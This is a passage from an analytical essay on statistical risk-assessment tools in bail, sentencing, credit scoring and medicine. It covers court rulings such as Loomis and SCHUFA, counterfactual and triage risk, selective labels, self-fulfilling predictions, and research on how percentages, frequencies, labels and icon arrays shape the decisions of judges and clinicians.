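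They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and made seven criticisms. Two are familiar from arrest data and from OXREC: the recorded outcome often differs from the one that matters, and the people a tool scores often differ from those in its training data. A third is that nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning. The other four are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that adjusting an algorithm can't fix its unequal performance across groups, that people change their behaviour in response to a tool, and that a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

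Wang and colleagues conclude that any such tool should be considered illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws, and they provide 27 questions for checking this. By the 2024 version, they were arguing that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

Most of these criticisms apply equally to a judge who decides without a tool. Judges also learn from arrests rather than crimes, can't foresee social outcomes very well and may treat groups unequally. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. If such flaws make a tool illegitimate by default, the same is true of judges' discretion, yet a county has to use at least one of them.

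A county can sometimes avoid relying on either a tool's prediction or a judge's. For example, it could send court reminders to everyone without predicting who will need them. If it does use a tool and the tool is faulty, the same error is repeated in every courtroom, whereas 62 judges would each make different errors. The tool's error is therefore more damaging, but also easier to find and correct.

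The demand for justification is sound if anyone who defends either a prediction tool or the existing practice has to compare the two on the same outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which Wang and the other three later wrote with many co-authors, treats a prediction tool as a change of policy whose effects on people need evaluating.

### Loomis and the required warnings

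The leading American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS bar charts that rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings when ruling out probation and sentenced him to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

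Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that COMPAS had assessed him as a member of a group. The court agreed that COMPAS works this way. It quoted Wisconsin's corrections department, which explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court held that group data can help a judge reach an individualized sentence as long as the score doesn't determine the outcome. It was also uneasy about judges settling such questions by intuition instead.

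Loomis also objected to the tool's use of gender. The court answered that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, so considering gender served defendants as well. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, under which even accurate generalisations can be unlawful. In 1976, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer, despite the statistics the state offered in its defence.

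Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits roughly follow the distinction between prevention and blame. They are not entirely coherent, because using low scores to keep some people out of prison means that higher scores help decide who goes in.

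Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list the limits in writing and should also warn the judge that

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how the tool weighs its inputs;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
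- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
- the tool was meant for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

None of these warnings includes a number, so a judge who reads them still doesn't know whether a "high" score goes with a reoffending rate of 30% or 70%. The court also thought it mattered that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about him in the report. Checking them would expose a wrong arrest count, but not a swapped formula like the one in OXREC.

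Loomis lost, partly because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If a judge's word is enough, the ban on letting a score determine the outcome will be hard to enforce.

### SCHUFA and automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Even then, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal justice.

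It was unclear how Article 22 applied when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but wouldn't reveal how it weighed the data, and said its clients made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. If the calculation didn't count as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have that duty but lack the information to fulfill it.

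Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on a German court's description, in which a poor score almost always leads to a refusal. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how much influence is too much when a score is less decisive. The American bail judges, who are outside EU law, overrode recommendations to detain so often that they were clearly making their own decisions. They overrode recommendations to release less often, which is harder to interpret because judges who decide for themselves would also rarely override advice they agree with.

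Regulators have begun to apply the ruling. datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog, describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier rejected a customer online within about a minute because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the Austrian authority prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent. The authority accepted that the supplier's own automated check was necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining it poorly. The same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving people boilerplate instead of meaningful explanations when it automatically rejected their credit card applications. Rijo (2026) sets out how Article 22 works in *Explaining automated decision-making*, prompted by a much larger fine of €825 million for Uber.

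Courts have also strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had turned down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court held that people must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision and how (heise online, *ECJ*).

Germany's top civil court then took up four cases about how much SCHUFA has to disclose. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) gives 21 October 2026 as the date set for the decision. The court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, which is more than Loomis could obtain about COMPAS. An appeal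 court in Dresden now has to rehear the four cases and decide how much SCHUFA must explain.

Germany has also changed its law on scoring. The old provision barred scores calculated only from addresses, so a lender could not judge people by their neighbourhood alone. Its replacement, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026 and uses Article 22's exception for decisions that a law authorises. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by the country's data protection authorities, stresses that § 37a does not itself permit a company to process anyone's data. The company needs a separate legal basis, even if a person makes the final decision.

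## Risk if nothing is done, and what acting would change

The threshold formula assumes that a restriction works equally well for everyone, when it may reduce one person's risk much more than another's. Suppose person A has a 20% risk of a new arrest if released without conditions and a 19% risk under supervision. Person B has a 12% risk without conditions and a 2% risk under supervision. A tool that ranks people by their risk without conditions puts A first. But supervising 100 people like A prevents one arrest, while supervising 100 people like B prevents ten.

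Each of these percentages is a counterfactual risk, the probability of the outcome under a stated action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Let p₀ be the risk without the intervention and p₁ the risk with it. If supervision does harm K to everyone who is under it, and a new arrest does harm H, then supervision is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > K

If an arrest is 20 times as bad as supervision, supervision is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of arrest by more than five percentage points. The judge should therefore supervise B but not A. A judge who knew only p₀ and assumed that supervision always works would supervise both, and would choose A if there were only one place.

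The risk without intervention is still useful because the benefit can't exceed it. Supervision can't lower a 4% risk by five points, so this judge can decline to supervise anyone whose risk is below 5% without knowing how well supervision works.

### Who gains most from help

Public programmes often direct help to the people most likely to fail without it. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested this approach on over 53,000 community college students in New York who had to renew their applications for federal financial aid. Randomly chosen students received extra reminders by text and email. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

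Athey and colleagues then used the results to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only some students. Choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly. The best policy started with students who had a middling chance of applying and left the least likely until last. Reminding half of the students this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

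Part of this pattern follows from how odds work. Raising the application rate from 37% to 43% multiplies the odds of applying by about 1.28. If a reminder multiplies every student's odds by that amount, someone with a 50% chance of applying gains about six points, and someone with a 10% chance gains only about 2.5. Choosing students with a simple model built on this assumption worked better than using a flexible machine-learning model, whose estimates of individual effects were noisy.

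*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found more support for using risk scores. Helping the people at highest risk tends to do more good than choosing at random. Choosing people by the estimated effect of helping them did better still, unless policymakers very strongly preferred to help high-risk people however little they gained. The relationship between risk and benefit depends on the intervention, so a county can't assume that the relationship found for text messages also holds for its supervision programme.

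### Which action a score assumes

A model trained on ordinary records predicts p₀ only if the people in those records went without the intervention. Suppose the county's judges released 500 of the 1,000 people with a 20% score without conditions and the other 500 under supervision. In the first group 150 people were arrested again, and in the second 50 were. The 20% is calibrated, because 200 of the 1,000 were arrested again, but it describes the mix of decisions that judges used to make. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the medical equivalent risk "under current care".

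The county also can't assume that p₀ is 30% and p₁ is 10%. Judges may have chosen supervision for people with a stable address, who would have had fewer arrests even without it.

In a well-known medical example of the danger, researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of death, whom doctors could treat at home. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, who had done well because hospitals often gave them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed that care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Some people in its data started taking statins after the study began, and the model doesn't account for this, so it may understate people's risk without treatment.

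Changing a model's input to see what an action would do can be just as misleading. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Doctors are more likely to prescribe the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, who have more heart disease. The model doesn't include that history, so the higher prediction with medication probably doesn't mean that the drug is harming her.

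### The triage score

Imai and colleagues want to replace risk scores with what they call triage scores, which give the probability that a person belongs to each of four groups. The groups depend on what would happen to the person under each of two decisions. The last three columns apply the groups to 100 people like A or B.

| Group | Arrest without intervention? | Arrest with it? | A, if it never backfires | A, if it often backfires | B, if it never backfires |
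|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 80 | 61 | 88 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 19 | 0 | 2 |

Both columns for A match its risks of 20% and 19%. Even a perfect experiment could not show which column is right, because nobody can try both release and intervention on the same person.

The next step is to assign a utility to each decision in each group. In their analysis of Utah courts, where the intervention is cash bail, Imai and colleagues set the cost of an arrest after release at 1. Cash bail costs c, and an arrest despite bail costs k. They also add regret. Setting bail for someone who would have had no arrest after release costs an extra r, and releasing someone who would have had no arrest on bail costs an extra r × k. Averaging over the four groups gives

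expected cost of release = p₀ + rk(1 − p₁)

expected cost of bail = c + kp₁ + r(1 − p₀)

so bail is better when

(1 + r)(p₀ − kp₁) > c + r(1 − k)

An ordinary risk score is the special case k = 0, where the rule no longer includes the risk under bail and becomes p₀ > (c + r)/(1 + r). If an arrest is equally bad under either decision, k = 1 and the rule is p₀ − p₁ > c/(1 + r), so the only prediction needed is how much bail lowers the risk.

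The choice of k can reverse the decisions for A and B. If c is 0.05 and r is 0.1, the risk-score rule sets bail for anyone whose risk is above 13.6%, which includes A but not B. With k = 1, the rule sets bail for anyone whose risk falls by more than 4.5 points, which includes B but not A.

Setting k to zero treats an arrest on bail as harmless, which is hard to defend to the victim of the crime. A court that relies on p₀ alone makes this judgment unless its intervention almost always works.

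The rule depends only on p₀ and p₁, even though there are four groups, because Imai and colleagues assume that utilities are additive. This means that how bad an outcome is under one decision can't depend on what would have happened under the other. The assumption excludes a judge who thinks that causing an arrest is worse than failing to prevent one. Such a judge would need to know whether supervising 100 people like A prevents one arrest, or prevents 20 and causes 19.

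### What changes in the Utah data

Imai and colleagues applied these utilities to 9,855 cases from a trial that randomly varied whether judges saw the PSA. They tried four levels of regret from 0 to 1 and varied c and k over the same range. For each combination, they estimated the best rule with at most two successive questions about a case, and compared its use of cash bail with the judges'.

The best rule changed a lot with the values. For example, with regret at 0.1 and missed court dates as the outcome, the best rule imposed much less cash bail when k was raised from zero, although the cost of bail itself stayed the same. Whether showing judges the PSA helped also depended on the utilities, and for some utilities the data were inconclusive. People who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether the tool helps. Imai and colleagues evaluate decisions and don't build a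 triage score that courts could adopt. The rules could also use race and gender, which a real court would probably have to leave out.

These estimates require knowing what would have happened if judges had decided differently. When the PSA recommended release but the judge had not seen it, 9.8% of the people released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Bail may have led to more arrests, or judges may have set it for people who were already more likely to be arrested again.

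To separate these explanations, Imai and colleagues assume unconfoundedness, which here means that they observe everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. This assumption is unusually plausible in Utah because judges decided from files without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files and used a language model to turn the arresting officers' statements into a few numerical features. But their data could still miss a telling detail in a statement, or something a judge found by searching criminal histories online. The assumption would be much less plausible in a court where the judge meets the defendant.

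The method also requires each kind of case to have some chance of receiving each decision. Judges released only about 520 people for whom the PSA had recommended something stricter, so there is less evidence about the effects of release in those cases.

Another assumption is that showing a judge the PSA in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who sees scores for only half of the defendants might ignore the scores to stay consistent, or apply patterns learned from them to the other half.

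### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call the missing outcomes of detained people the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. The same problem affects lenders, who never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Suppose the county's judges released 1,000 people with a 20% score and detained another 250 with the same score, and 20% of those released were arrested again. If 40% of the detained people would have been arrested after release, the true rate for all 1,250 is 24%. The files alone are compatible with any rate from 16%, if none of the 250 would have been arrested, to 36%, if all would. A reliability diagram based on the released people would still show perfect calibration at 20%.

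*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates the risk of people whom a judge was willing to release, while its users want to know the risk of everyone who comes before the court. More data of the same kind won't fix this. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the records may contain few or no similar people whom judges released.

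*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that tools cannot predict rare violence accurately, and it defends relying on data from released defendants. It accepts that these defendants are probably less dangerous than detained ones. But it argues that if detained defendants are far more dangerous, judges are already identifying them without an algorithm. It adds that if an algorithm can't outperform judges on released defendants, there is little reason to trust it on detained ones.

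The dilemma is a fair challenge to someone selling a tool, but it doesn't tell us the missing rate, because judges could be good at spotting danger in some detained people and wrong about many others. Angelova and colleagues' comparison of lenient and strict judges comes closer to an answer.

A randomised trial can answer some questions despite the missing outcomes. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the PSA in a random subset of cases. They counted it as a mistake to release someone who then had a bad outcome, or to set cash bail for someone who would have had no bad outcome after release. Only the first kind of mistake appears in the records.

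The number of unnecessary bail decisions equals the number of people who would have had no bad outcome if released, minus the number the judge released who had none. Nobody knows the first number. But because the cases in which the judge saw the PSA were chosen at random, such people make up about the same share of cases with and without the PSA, and that share cancels when the researchers subtract one mistake rate from the other. They can therefore estimate whether showing the PSA changes the number of mistakes without knowing how many mistakes the judge makes.

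### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a score can change the outcomes that analysts later use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worse prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

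Some invented figures show how this can look like success.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before the model | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months. Yet the model is now better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die. If equal numbers of patients have fast- and slow-growing tumours, its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

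Checking calibration would reveal the change here, since 20% of the patients with a 40% prediction survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved outcomes, at least in their setting. If 40% of a group survived under the old treatment and 40% survive under the new one, then either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the group's survival rate.

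That setting is narrow. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. In the county, 1,000 people share one score, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. Supervision might prevent 30 arrests among the 400 people without jobs but lead to 30 more among the 600 with jobs, if some of them lose their jobs because of appointments. The score would stay calibrated at 20% even though supervision had changed who was arrested. Stable calibration is a good reason to check whether a tool changes decisions, but it doesn't prove that the tool has no effect.

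Conversely, a useful tool can look broken. Suppose the 20% is the risk without supervision, and judges supervise all 1,000 people because of it, which halves the number of new arrests to 100. The tool now seems to overstate the risk on the reliability diagram. If an analyst relabels 20% as 10%, judges who supervise people with a predicted risk above 15% will stop supervising this group, and arrests will return to 200. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI centre on predictive performance, but regulators can't tell such a success from a failure by that measure. They recommend randomly giving some doctors access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

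A prediction is hardest to check when acting on it prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. These patients die, which matches the prediction whether or not they could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The difference matters to the patient, but the hospital's records look the same in both cases.

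Treatments can also improve without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10% don't get ECMO, a type of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse. Even if better machines could later save them, no new cases would show it.

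### What to put beside the number

The display should state what action a score assumes and which people it is based on. For the person with the 20% score, a county with suitable records could write, "Of 1,000 people with this score whom judges released without conditions, 200 were arrested again before trial." If some of the 1,000 were under supervision, the display should explain that the 20% is an average over releases with and without supervision. It should also give the number of people with the same score whom judges detained, because their outcomes are missing.

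The display also needs to show how acting would change the risk. If a trial has measured how much supervision lowers the risk for similar people, the reviewer should see both risks, such as 12% without it and 2% with it. If nobody has measured the effect, the display should state that, because reviewers who see a high score may otherwise assume that intervening works. The display also shouldn't let reviewers switch "supervision" from no to yes and watch the score change, unless the developers designed and tested the model to predict the effect of supervision.

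## Ways of showing a probability

The county could tell the judge that 200 of 1,000 people with this score had a new arrest, or that the risk is 20%. Both give the same rate, but people may make different decisions depending on which one they read.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied this effect among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who judge whether patients are dangerous. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) describes one comparison from this research, in which clinicians read another expert's assessment of a hospital patient. Among clinicians told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21%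 of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

At least one clinician in five would have decided differently depending on whether a patient's risk of violence was written as "a 20% chance" or "20 out of every 100." Follow-up studies suggested that this was because the percentage made clinicians picture one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while the frequency made them picture the violent patients. Slovic, Peters and colleagues compare this with a 1994 experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with seven red beans in 100 over a bowl with one in ten, although they knew the odds were worse.

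The effect on clinicians is narrower than it first seemed. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a 2002 survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that frequencies led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. Vivid descriptions of the violence also made only this group more cautious. The wording may influence a county's judges too, though not necessarily as strongly.

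### Six versions of the same score

| Format | What the judge might see | What the judge can recover | What is lost or easily misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "20%" | The rate | The group and the period, unless the label names them |
| Frequency | "200 of 1,000 people with this score had a new arrest" | The rate, the group and its size | The 800 others are easy to forget |
| Band | "Moderate risk" | A range, if there is a key | The rate within the range, and who chose its limits |
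| Words | "A new arrest is unlikely" | Roughly which side of even | Each reader supplies a different number |
| Icon array | 100 figures, 20 of them coloured | The rate, and both groups at once | Fine differences, such as 20% against 20.4% |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots along a timeline, four of them before the trial date | The rate, and when an arrest might happen | Unfamiliar readers may take the dots for real cases |

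The dotplot needs a forecast of when people have new arrests, as well as the county's score. Each of its 20 dots stands for a 5% chance, so four dots before the trial date show a 20% chance of a new arrest by then. The forecast determines where the dots go. Without it, the plot would be a small icon array with four of its 20 dots coloured.

### Percentages and frequencies

"The chance of a new arrest is 20%" leaves out the group and the period that the figure applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends sentences such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". It finds "10% of those with pre-diabetes" just as clear, so the improvement comes from naming the group and the period, which either a percentage or a frequency can do. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*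 advises against the phrase "your risk" because the statistics describe groups and leave out much about the individual.

Many guides recommend frequencies over percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, for example, describes statements like "X out of 100 people like you" as consistently easier to understand. The evidence for single probabilities is much less consistent. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles on how well patients and the public find, remember, compare and classify such numbers and calculate with them. Most of the evidence was weak or insufficient. On finding and remembering a number, one of the more credible studies favoured percentages, another found no difference, and two others contradicted each other.

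Part of the disagreement is about terms. Ancker and colleagues use "natural frequencies" only for a set of related counts from one group of people, such as those a doctor might use to work out what a positive test means. The county's employment figures are natural frequencies in this sense, because a judge can see, without using a formula for updating odds, that 60 of the 600 people with jobs had a new arrest. Evidence that natural frequencies help people reason from one probability to another doesn't show that "200 of 1,000" alone works better than "20%", because reading a single figure doesn't involve that kind of reasoning.

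There is better evidence that formats change how large a risk seems. In the COVID-19 study, risks seemed lowest as percentages, higher as "x out of 100", higher still as "x out of 1000", and highest as "1 in x". Percentages also produced the least variation between readers. The risks in that study went as low as 1 in 10,000, far below the county's 20%. Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, also list "1 in X" among the formats that affect perceptions and feelings, but they found far weaker evidence that formats change what people do. The result about Mr Jones's discharge, which is old, is therefore unusual in directly showing an effect on decisions.

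Percentages seem to make risks look smaller and frequencies larger, so the COVID-19 study suggests showing both. The county could write "20% (200 of 1,000 people with this score)". It should use the same denominator throughout, because people calculate better when denominators match. It should leave out decimals, since one large study in the review found that each extra decimal place made a percentage harder to remember.

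A display also frames the score as a danger if it mentions only the 200 arrests, and as reassuring if it mentions only the 800 people without an arrest. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that such framing affects risky choices. People in the COVID-19 study preferred reading about survivors to reading about deaths, but may have understood the survivor numbers less well. The study recommends giving the number of deaths and then restating it once as the number of survivors. A court can do the same by adding "and 800 did not" after the number of arrests.

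### Bands and words

Suppose the county labels every score of 20% or higher "high risk". Of 500 people with this label, 300 have a score of 20% and 200 have a score of 45%, and both scores are calibrated. Then 60 + 90 = 150 of them, or 30%, will have a new arrest, and the other 70% of people labelled "high risk" will not.

A judge with a threshold of 25% who knows only the label and its 30% rate will restrict all 500 people. With the scores, the same judge would restrict the 200 people at 45% and release the 300 at 20%. The label therefore leads to 240 needless restrictions and prevents 60 arrests. A threshold of 25% means that a missed arrest is three times as bad as a needless restriction, so if C is the harm of one needless restriction, the label leaves the judge worse off by 240C − 180C, or 60C. If the county raised the bottom of the band from 20% to 25%, the 300 people would become "moderate"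 and the judge would release them, although nothing about them had changed, so whoever sets the limit in effect makes the decision for this judge.

Labels also mislead people about probabilities. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) tested several formats on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Those told only that a defendant was a "medium risk" severely overestimated the chance of violence. Their sentencing and release choices did not differ from other participants', which again suggests that formats affect perceptions more reliably than decisions.

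Supporters of labels argue for them on the grounds that people interpret percentages differently. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used labels in their experiment partly because some studies treat 75% confidence as high and others treat it as medium. Replacing 75% with "high" hides this disagreement from readers without resolving it. Readers who are given the number can disagree about whether it counts as high while still working from the same probability.

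Readers often interpret probability words differently from how the writer intended. David Budescu and colleagues tested phrases from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which define "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Readers tended to interpret such phrases as probabilities much closer to 50% than the definitions allow, but printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, gave better agreement with the intended meaning than words alone and made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones.

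The direction of the error depends on the setting. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, readers who saw only words thought side effects were more likely than did readers who saw words and numbers, and their estimates were less accurate. The difference was largest for rare side effects. A judge who reads that a violent arrest is "possible" might likewise imagine a probability well above the true 4%. Words help explain what a number refers to, but a reviewer who must compare the risk with a threshold needs the number.

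The form on which reviewers record their own estimates also affects their answers. Clinicians in the 2000 survey gave lower probabilities when the answer scale offered more choices at the low end. They also gave lower estimates on a frequency scale than on a probability scale, but for the same estimate, those using the frequency scale rated the patient as riskier. If a county asks judges for an impression before showing them the score, it should give them all the same scale, or it will mistake differences between forms for differences between judges.

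### Icon arrays

An icon array for a 20% probability shows the 80 people in 100 who did not have the outcome as well as the 20 who did, which makes the 80 harder to overlook. In *Too Worried to Judge*, readers found medical probabilities easier to understand as icons than as written frequencies, and their ratings were more sensitive to differences between probabilities. The format had no clear effect on what they recommended.

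Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people remember numbers better from arrays of human figures than from arrays of blocks. They also found that showing only the affected people changes how large the risk seems. Such an array would show the judge 20 coloured figures but not the total they are part of, which removes the main reason for using an array.

### Dotplots and the bus stop

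Quantile dotplots became popular with researchers partly because of a 2018 experiment in which Michael Fernandes and colleagues gave people 40 forecasts of when a bus would arrive and asked when they would go to the stop. Participants earned coins for time at their destination and for time spent on other things before leaving, and lost coins while waiting. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for the next one, about half an hour later. The researchers compared dotplots with density curves, cumulative curves, intervals, short sentences and a single predicted time. They concluded that the 50-dot plot and the cumulative curve worked best.

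Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, reanalysed the experiment by calculating what a perfectly rational player would earn. In one version of the game, this player would average 1,171.8 coins with the forecasts. Without them, the player would always leave at the best fixed time and average 1,078.7 coins, or 92% of the maximum. In the other two versions, a player without forecasts would earn 90% and 96% of the maximum. The original study had reported that about 80% of decisions with the 50-dot plot achieved at least 90% of the maximum, which is much less impressive given that a player could average about that much without the forecasts. Participants also had little reason to study the forecasts, because using them perfectly in all 40 rounds would have earned less than 30 cents extra.

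In the reanalysis, short sentences giving a one-sided range, such as "a 60% chance that the bus comes after 12 minutes", ranked first in all three versions. Out of ten displays, the 50-dot plot came fourth in two versions and eighth in the third. The new ranking isn't decisive either, because Wu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs and averaged over all rounds, whereas the original ranking used only the last round. But this experiment no longer firmly supports the claim that dotplots are the best display for such decisions.

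Wu and colleagues' method also shows where people went wrong by splitting their losses into two parts. Swap regret, measured here for people's own choices instead of a tool's predictions, was a large source of loss. Failing to take in information from the display caused less loss. Most participants could tell one forecast from another but had trouble using forecasts to choose a good departure time.

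*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), by Kale, Kay and Hullman, shows the opposite problem. Participants saw predicted scores in a fantasy sports game and decided whether to pay for a new player. According to Wu and colleagues, the participants made nearly the best decisions their information allowed, but did badly when asked to state a related probability. Dotplots lost the least information on that probability question. A county that tests a display only by asking judges to read off the number could therefore choose the wrong one, so it also needs to look at the decisions they make.

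Readers new to dotplots need an explanation of the format. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), readers who did not know the format found it fuzzier than a smooth density curve, but another group found it more concrete after an explanation.

### Showing how sure a model is

Some tools give an answer, such as "benign", and a probability that the answer is right. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested ways of showing this probability to 50 people without medical training, most of them young and well educated. Each participant judged 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of which were melanomas. They gave a first answer, saw a model's answer and made a final decision. One group saw no confidence figure, a second the model's raw percentage, a third a calibrated percentage, and a fourth the calibrated figure as a frequency.

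People who use confidence sensibly should switch to the model's answer more often when the model is more confident. Only the frequency group did so. Calibrating the percentage had no detectable effect on switching.

This is weak evidence for frequencies in general. The frequency group had only about a dozen members, who disagreed with the model roughly 100 times in total. The wording they read also added information to the percentage. Where the third group saw 72% confidence, the frequency group read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. A calibrated 72% could be written as "72 of 100 lesions like this one are benign". The longer sentence draws attention to the model's mistakes, which may have changed behaviour regardless of the frequency format.

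No display stopped people from following bad advice. When the model was wrong and a participant had initially disagreed with it, the participant switched to the wrong answer in 44% of cases without a confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated one and 57% with the frequency. Chance could explain these differences. Showing confidence can't solve the problem by itself. The model classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. Someone who sensibly gives more weight to confident answers would be more likely to switch to the wrong answer in this case.

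With the model's help, participants' accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, compared with 80% for the model alone. But accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad, and the participants clearly did not. They initially called 59% of the lesions cancer, despite having learned that cancer was much less common. The model's advice reduced false alarms from 321 to 215 and increased missed cancers from 32 to 34. By these numbers, the advice helped unless one missed cancer is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

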